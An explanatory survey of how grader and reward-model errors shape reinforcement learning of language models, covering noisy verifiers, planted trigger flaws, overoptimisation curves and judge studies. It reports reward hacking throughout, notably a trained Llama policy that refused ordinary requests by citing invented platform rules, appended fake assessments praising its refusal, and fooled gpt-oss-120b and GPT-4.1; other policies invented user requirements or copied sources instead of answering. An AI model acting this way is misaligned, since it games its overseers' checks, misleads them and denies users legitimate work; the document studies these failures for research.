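In this model, a larger $J$ makes learning faster but doesn't change the endpoint. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a grader that has $J = 0.5$ as with a perfect one.

They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the result of each problem's test suite as correct and randomly flipped it at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

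| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning moved in the predicted direction in every setting. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, so the experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the endpoint.

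The two graders with $J = 0.3$ also gave different results, and the formula helps to explain why. When about 13% of attempts are right, a grader that rejects 70% of right programs gives few rewards, which makes $\sigma$ small and the gap about 1.6. A grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs has a larger $\sigma$ and a gap of about 0.7. (The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because nearly three quarters of the first grader's groups would contain no accepted attempt at all.)

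In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the rates of random false positives and false negatives separately. The best test score during training was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. False positives did more harm in this comparison, but it used one random seed, and they warn that such differences don't establish a general preference for one type of error over the other.

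### Limits of "rate, not fate"

The result about endpoints assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on $J$, so a noisier grader leaves the policy with more wrong answers however long training lasts. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a policy that learns more slowly still gives more wrong answers when the budget runs out.

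*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that tolerance of random errors varies widely. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with the grades flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct grades. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the grades flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping, and found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of that loss may come from the training setup.

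There is also an apparent exception at $J = 0$. In *Spurious Rewards*, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits as a side effect, and that the model saw the benchmark's problems before reinforcement learning began. Whatever the cause, a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the grader is informative.

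### Errors that the policy can learn

A policy can't learn to exploit a random error, because a wrong proof that passes once is no more likely than another to pass the next time. Many real graders make systematic errors, which depend on something in the prompt or the output. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited programs that check answers to maths problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A policy can learn to avoid the formats that a checker rejects and to make the mistakes that it accepts.

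Suppose the policy trained against the proof grader with $J = 0.7$ finds a style of bogus argument that the grader almost always passes, and starts using it in most of its wrong proofs. The grader now accepts 95% of wrong proofs and still accepts 90% of right ones, so $J$ is −0.05. If 10% of attempts are still right, a right proof now gets an average advantage of −0.20 and a wrong one gets +0.02. Training now favors wrong proofs over right ones, even though the mean reward has risen from 0.27 to 0.945. The grader itself hasn't changed, but its false positive rate has risen because the policy now writes different wrong proofs.

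The share of right answers can start to fall while $J$ is still well above zero, because $J$ averages over all wrong attempts and training can shift the policy towards the ones that pass. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, 60% use the trick and 30% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the policy has one adjustable number for each kind. The grader accepts all attempts of the first two kinds and rejects the third, so $J$ is 0.33. The policy samples the trick six times as often as the right answer, so training raises the trick's number six times as much. The trick's share then grows so quickly that the share of right answers falls. The result from Rad and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing.

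### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the effect of systematic errors by adding flaws to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so they could measure the true reward throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four attempts at each sum, and then tested them on 500 new sums. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right when sampled at the training temperature.

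| Planted flaw | Qwen, right on first attempt | OLMo, right on first attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
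| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo's run with random false negatives was still 13.5 points behind at the end, so "delay" understates the harm. In the other runs, random errors did modest harm, as Rad and colleagues would predict.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policy could find another way to give right answers that the grader would accept. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned a less useful method, repeating English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English. Both policies then improved at the sums. If the grader rejects every answer in an entire subject, the policy can't find one that it accepts,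 and training on that subject teaches it nothing.

The plateau arose because the grader gave any answer within 10% of the right number the same reward as an exact one. At the start, many wrong answers were further off than that, and the grader rejected them. The policy therefore learned to get closer, which also made more of its answers exactly right. By about step 50, nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the false positive rate was near 1.

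At that point the grades hardly vary, so the signal almost disappears, for the reason given in the previous section. Suppose that at first 20% of answers are right and the grader accepts 10% of the wrong ones. About 27% of groups of four then get identical grades. If later 60% of answers are right and the grader accepts 98% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 97%. The few groups that still produce an update contain an answer that is far off, so they teach the policy to avoid large errors but not to get the last few digits right.

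The word "Certainly" led to a plateau in a similar way. The policy put the word at the start of its answers and mostly still did the arithmetic properly, but answers that began with it earned full reward whether or not the result was right. With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, in place of the working that had produced right answers.

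The collapse suggests that the sign of $J$ does not reliably predict the outcome. The "python" grader accepted every right answer, so $J$ could never fall below 0, but accuracy still dropped almost to zero.

The plateaued policies had not lost the ability to solve the sums. With 16 attempts at each sum, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect grader. The policy trained on "python" solved 4.0%. Plateaus were also much easier to repair than collapses. Using the perfect grader at every tenth step mostly turned a plateau into a delay in learning, but preventing collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

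The same outcomes appeared with two other training algorithms and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The task is narrow, and the researchers chose flaws that were easy to find. But Gupta and Joshi's review includes similar cases with flaws that nobody planted. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to approve typical opening phrases, 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

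### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A false positive rate measured before training doesn't show which mistakes the policy will learn to make more often. Egashira and colleagues found two things that helped predict this.

One is how often the policy already produces the trigger. The other is what they call *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same problem, and negative if they are right less often. To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

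| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers, but it was rarer. Right answers without the phrase earned the same reward, and the policy stopped using it before it became dominant. The last two phrases tended to appear in sound reasoning, so rewarding them led to plateaus.

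The starting policy matters too. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other policies did not harm it. But it did worse than the base models when the flaw involved "Certainly", and it collapsed under most versions of the grader that accepted near misses. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already give nearly correct answers at the start, so rewarding them taught it little.

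Another test halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the grader accepted only those that were slightly too high, or only those that were slightly too low. This grader made fewer errors at the start than the original, but the trained policies were worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

How reliably a trick works also matters. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, learning was slow but the policies no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trick and learned almost normally. The average in $J$ therefore seems less useful than comparing how often the grader accepts right answers with how often it accepts the most successful mistake that the policy makes regularly. Right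 answers earned twice the trick's average reward at 50%, but the same reward at 100%, where the result depended on which was more common and whether the policy could do both at once.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Experiments with planted triggers show what can go wrong, but not how much harm ordinary flaws do. To measure that harm, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analysis and the threshold for harm before collecting the data. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 different tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, in five runs with the original tests and five with the extra tests, and used the extra tests to measure success on new problems.

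The policies trained on the original, weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward in training. On new problems they were 0.20 points behind, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75, below the threshold of 1.5. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to performance on new problems.

The null result is less reassuring because the total improvement was only about two points on average across the new problems. A loss of 1.5 points would have been most of that gain, and a loss of 0.75 about a third of it. Two other small models gave broadly similar results on average, though the uncertainty was wider for one.

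The errors were concentrated in certain problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and marked a problem as leaky if any program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for leaky problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% for the other problems. A closer audit found that about half of the false positives were actually wrong. Most of the rest came from faults in the extra tests or disagreements about what the problem required.

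The harm may also have been concentrated, though the evidence for this is weaker. Policies trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind on new problems that the audit marked as leaky, and 0.03 points behind on the other new problems. Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, and five problems accounted for 60% of the gap. The sign reversed in a second model, and the estimate for a third was inconclusive.

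The policies don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the share didn't grow in longer, 800-step runs with the two other models. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. On the problem that produced false positives most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

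Weak tests may matter more on longer tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 software-repair tasks and found 5,351 where a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward. In controlled comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter model, strengthening the weak tests improved performance on new tasks, even though the model seemed to master fewer of the training tasks. The repair tasks involve many steps of reading and editing code, and the model had much more room to improve than Zhang's did. So Zhang's result is better read as a finding about small models on short problems than as evidence that weak tests are generally harmless.

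### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random errors usually just delay learning, whereas a false positive that the policy learns to exploit can stop or reverse its progress. Systematic errors that the policy doesn't learn to exploit tend to do limited or gradual damage, and Gupta and Joshi put Zhang's weak tests in this category.

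The same distinction helps reconcile two papers with seemingly contradictory titles. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* studied random flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied answer keys that contained a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these wrong keys lowered the average score across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts one particular mistake, so $J$ is negative for that question whenever the policy makes that mistake. An average over the whole dataset can hide this, because the overall $J$ can still be close to 0.9 when 10% of the keys are wrong and the checker is otherwise perfect.

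This classification is easier to apply after training than before, because it depends on what the policy exploited. Gupta and Joshi found no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose part of an explanation. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects the others. If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer on only a few prompts, the rejections on the rest make the policy less likely to give it on any prompt. If the grader accepts it on most prompts, the policy learns to give it in general.

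One experiment tested whether grading errors do more harm when problems share them, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the number of errors built into the grader stayed fixed while the number of problems sharing a wrong answer varied. Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted mistake, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one mistake, 16.0% of rewarded answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy was 84%. The difference disappeared when the policy had separate parameters for each problem.

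The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, half of them below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, all ten ended with far more wrong answers than they started with. The comparison between shared and separate mistakes came out the same way at every learning rate where training was stable, but whether wrong answers rose or fell depended on the settings.

The idea fits the contrast between the two larger experiments fairly well. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passed one MBPP problem's tests would rarely pass another's. But Zhang's false positives mostly persisted, and the toy model suggests they should have declined. One possible reason is that wrong programs for different problems have less in common than identical wrong answers to different multiplications, so a rejection on one problem does little to discourage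 mistakes on another. Li and colleagues offer the idea only as a hypothesis.

If it is right, developers should look first for mistakes that the grader accepts across many prompts. In the multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of grading errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. A low error rate isn't enough to show that a grader is safe to train against. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* describes a simple case where the grader checked only the format of the answer. The policy earned nearly the maximum reward, but its accuracy rose only about a third as much as with exact grading, so the run would have looked successful from the reward curve alone.

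## Training too long against a fixed learned grader

Developers usually train a reward model once, on outputs from an early policy or from other models, and then keep it fixed while they train the policy against it for hundreds or thousands of steps. At first the proxy reward and the true reward rise together. When overoptimisation sets in, the true reward levels off and often falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

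Egashira and colleagues saw something similar after planting known flaws in a pass-or-fail grader. But nobody knows in advance where a reward model's errors are, and the model being trained tends to find them.

### Why hard selection also selects errors

The effect is easiest to see without any training. Suppose the policy writes $n$ proofs and the grader picks the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$. Treat each score as the proof's true quality plus a grading error. The top-scoring proof is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the top proof's lead in score over a typical proof is error.

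In that simple case, choosing from more proofs still raises true quality, but only half as fast as the score. For true quality to fall, some bad outputs must get very high scores. Suppose the grader ranks ordinary proofs perfectly but gives the highest score to a kind of worthless text that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary proofs have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the worthless text has a quality of −2.

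| Proofs to choose from | Chance that the worthless text is among them | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.15 |

The average proxy score rises in every row. An audit of 300 random proofs would miss the flaw 97% of the time, so the grader could look perfect before anyone used it to select strongly among proofs.

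Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling picks the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts. The two can be compared by their KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, this is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for ten attempts and 8.2 for 10,000.

### The curves from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward rises and falls. Having people grade every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

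Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the grader's errors reduce the gain.

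The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. It reaches zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.48 when $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of ${d^*}^2 \approx 55$. If training continues, the gain drops to 1.21 at a divergence of 150 and to zero at about 403.

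The position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the peak would come at a divergence of 106 instead of 55. The early part of a run gives little information about $\beta$, so fitting a curve to it is a poor way to decide when to stop.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't raise the gold reward at that divergence. In their runs, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

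### What more preference data buys

More data makes a reward model more accurate, so the peak should come later and be higher. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

Their theory treats optimisation as choosing from a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The grader's knowledge comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

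$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms are separate limits, one set by the policy's divergence and the other by the comparison data. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, and a divergence of $K$ allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the grader has no information about any others. Once the policy has diverged far enough to use all that information, further divergence can't help. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound.

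The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. Its grader scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so a policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected true reward. The true reward then levels off but never drops. Actual reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, which causes the decline.

To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they sampled 8,192 answers, let the grader pick the best of $N$ for many values of $N$, and recorded the highest average gold reward. Four two-parameter curves fitted the results for the smallest grader as follows:

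| Peak gain grows with | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Square root of the logarithm of $M$ | 0.992 |
| Logarithm of $M$ | 0.990 |
| Square root of $M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ itself | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but they barely separate the two logarithmic curves. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's real ranking, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest grader slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The square root of the logarithm fitted the larger graders better, and with clean labels the difference was statistically significant.

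The choice between the two curves makes little practical difference within the range tested. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in data raises peak gain, as a share of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. These shares depend on the shape of each curve, not on its fitted coefficients.

| Increase in comparisons | Square root of logarithm | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 41% | 37% |
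| 6,000 to 60,000 | 36% | 37% |
| 300,000 to 3 million (beyond the data) | 30% | 37% |

Each step requires ten times as much data as the one before and gives about the same improvement or a little less. More data also justifies stronger selection, but the theory's upper limit on useful divergence rises by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in $M$, which corresponds to choosing from ten times as many answers.

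The experiments leave out policy training and human preferences, which Aouad and colleagues list as future work. The gold standard was a model, and the graders selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. A policy in training can start producing answers that would hardly ever appear among 8,192 samples from the original.

### Grader size and policy size

A policy larger than its grader might find the grader's errors quickly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the policy and the grader in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the labels, and treated its preferences as the gold standard. Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict those preferences.

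The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and learned by online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). In each round, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the results gave each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. A policy rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

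Judges larger than the policy still raised its peak rating. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the peak was 1488 with a judge of the same size, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A larger policy also helped, even when its judge was smaller, and an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1736, the highest peak of all. In a rough fit across the runs, each doubling of the policy added 176 points and each doubling of the judge added 136. A policy can therefore improve a good deal when trained with a grader smaller than itself, at least for a few hundred steps.

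Policy size had a different effect when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, still had the highest peak, but it reached that peak at about step 130 and then began to decline.

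One possible explanation is that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, although Raychev and colleagues say they can't establish the cause from their data. Larger policies may also just change more in each step. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Either way, a stopping point that worked for a small policy may be far too late for a large one.

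The judges' accuracy before policy training was a poor guide to these outcomes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak. Even among versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

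In another comparison, the more accurate judge produced the better policy only if training stopped in time. One judge was a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for judging, with an accuracy of about 83%. The other was the same model without that training, and its accuracy was only about 60%. The policy trained with the first judge climbed to 803 but dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the second stood at 542.

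Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the ratings. In a shorter set of runs, ratings peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty and 1122 with the weakest. Besides overoptimising, a policy can therefore lose true reward by staying so close to its starting point that it misses improvements it could have learned from the grader.

All these ratings depend on the gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best stage shared the same opening line, and people who read several of them would presumably dislike the repetition. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the stories from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance.

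### Judges that learn from a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a policy does to earn a high gold score. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores.

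The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching that model's scores. The researchers trained three small policies with GRPO against these fixed judges for up to 1,200 steps.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) said almost nothing about how training would turn out:

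| Judge used in training | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only to match the scores | 85.1 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
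| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

The non-reasoning judges produced ordinary overoptimisation. Most policies ended up scoring close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. Larger judges raised the peak gpt-oss-120b rating and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

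With the reasoning judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b, both scores rose together. From the scores alone, the problem appeared to be solved. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which suggested that the policies had found something new.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it replied that a platform policy forbade such writing. It then added text that made its answer appear finished, followed by what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It did this consistently in the more than 100 outputs that the researchers checked.

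gpt-oss-120b's original grading prompt already warned against manipulative outputs, because earlier policies had produced some. The researchers added rules aimed at this particular pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, where it compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, it scored only 39.1%.

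A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, did better still, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions. Its outputs added requirements that the user had never stated but that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark the other answer down. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting policy.

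In these experiments gpt-oss-120b never graded the policy during training. It only supplied examples for a much smaller judge, yet an 8-billion-parameter policy still learned to produce outputs that gpt-oss-120b scored too highly. The most likely reason is that the small judge had copied its teacher's weaknesses along with its skill, so exploiting the judge's mistakes also raised the teacher's score. A poorer copy would have made more mistakes of its own, and exploiting those would not have raised the teacher's score. A "gold" score from a model is thus another proxy, which training can push past its useful range even when the policy is never trained on it. The same caution applies to the curves from Gao and colleagues and to both of the 2026 scaling studies, because all of them used a model as the gold standard.

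Liu and colleagues found reasoning judges better, while Raychev and colleagues usually found them worse. This may be because the judges most like the gold judge did best in both cases. In the work by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge reasoned before scoring, and the judges that had learned its reasoning did best. In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge gave only a verdict, and the judges that worked the same way usually did best. Raychev and colleagues mention, but did not test, the possibility that such judges share the gold judge's preferences. If so, neither experiment shows which kind of judge gives people better answers.

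### Judge scores and checked answers

Tasks with known answers avoid the problem, because researchers can check the judge's scores against those answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths questions, using the models' own judgements as the reward. The judge graded each answer without an answer key. Zhou also suppressed the models' usual reasoning, which kept them weak at the task.

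During training, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. If the judge passed every right answer, its false positive rate must have risen from 65% to about 93%. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that looked more plausible.

When Zhou required unanimous approval from judges from three model families, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Using stronger judges, or instructing judges to work out the answer again, didn't eliminate these errors either. The suppressed reasoning makes this an unfavorable case, since a policy that gets most questions right gives judges far fewer wrong answers to accept. But the result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a second model may share the first one's blind spots.

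A simple programmed check can sometimes expose the gap. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to audit other AI agents by drawing them into breaking rules, such as changing data without asking the user to confirm. A language-model judge supplied part of the reward. Between early and late stages of training, the number of violations of the confirmation rule reported by the judge rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for unconfirmed changes found none at any stage. The program might have missed some subtle violations, but it is very unlikely to have missed all 302.

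High scores can also go with worse answers. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers often assess such models with a judge that checks whether an answer is faithful to the documents but isn't given the correct answer. Running a judge on every attempt is expensive, so Nagori trained the models on cheaper measures of word overlap that approximate what these judges check.

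The policies learned to copy the documents. A copied passage is faithful to its source, so a judge of this kind would rate it highly whether or not it answers the question. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, the trained policies averaged 21% accuracy, counting only answers they stated themselves, compared with 51% for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

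The experiment shows that a policy can come to exploit a judge's weakness by training on a crude imitation of the judge's criteria, much as the Llama policy came to mislead gpt-oss-120b. Because the judge wasn't used in training, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy trains directly against a judge.

The average judge score also hid some of the damage. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used measure, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. The average therefore covers only the remaining answers, which may not be representative. Penalizing badly formatted output, a common way to discourage such tricks, also backfired. The copying rate was 99% in runs with the penalty and 27% in runs that only cleaned up the text.

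Some of the tricks were fairly harmless. Policies that repeated the question in a marked part of the output stayed as accurate as before. Policies that answered first and then copied from the documents only gave the reader extra text to skip. Accuracy fell when the copied passage replaced the answer.

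## Learning to do better than the grader can do itself

A bad grader can hold a policy back or lead it astray, but the grader's own ability doesn't set a simple upper limit. In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the highest-rated policy had twice as many parameters as the judge that trained it. Whether a policy can exceed its grader depends on what "exceed" means. For the proof-writing model, it could mean that:

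- the policy writes better proofs than the grader could write;
- the policy's proofs are right more often than the grader's verdicts are;
- the policy improves in ways that the grader can't detect.

A policy can become better than its grader at writing proofs and giving correct answers. It can also improve in ways the grader can't detect, but only as a side effect, because the scores don't reward those improvements.

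### The argument for a ceiling

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states the claim bluntly: a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge". *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives the information theory that seems to support it. By a result called the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model therefore can't hold more information about people's preferences than its training data did, and sampling from the policy can't create any. To get from there to a general ceiling on the policy, the argument needs five steps:

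1. During training, the policy learns which outputs are good only from the grader's scores.
2. No way of processing those scores can add information about quality.
3. Training therefore can't favor one output over another unless the grader scores them differently.
4. A grader can't recognise a good output that it couldn't have produced.
5. If 30% of the grader's verdicts are wrong, the policy will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

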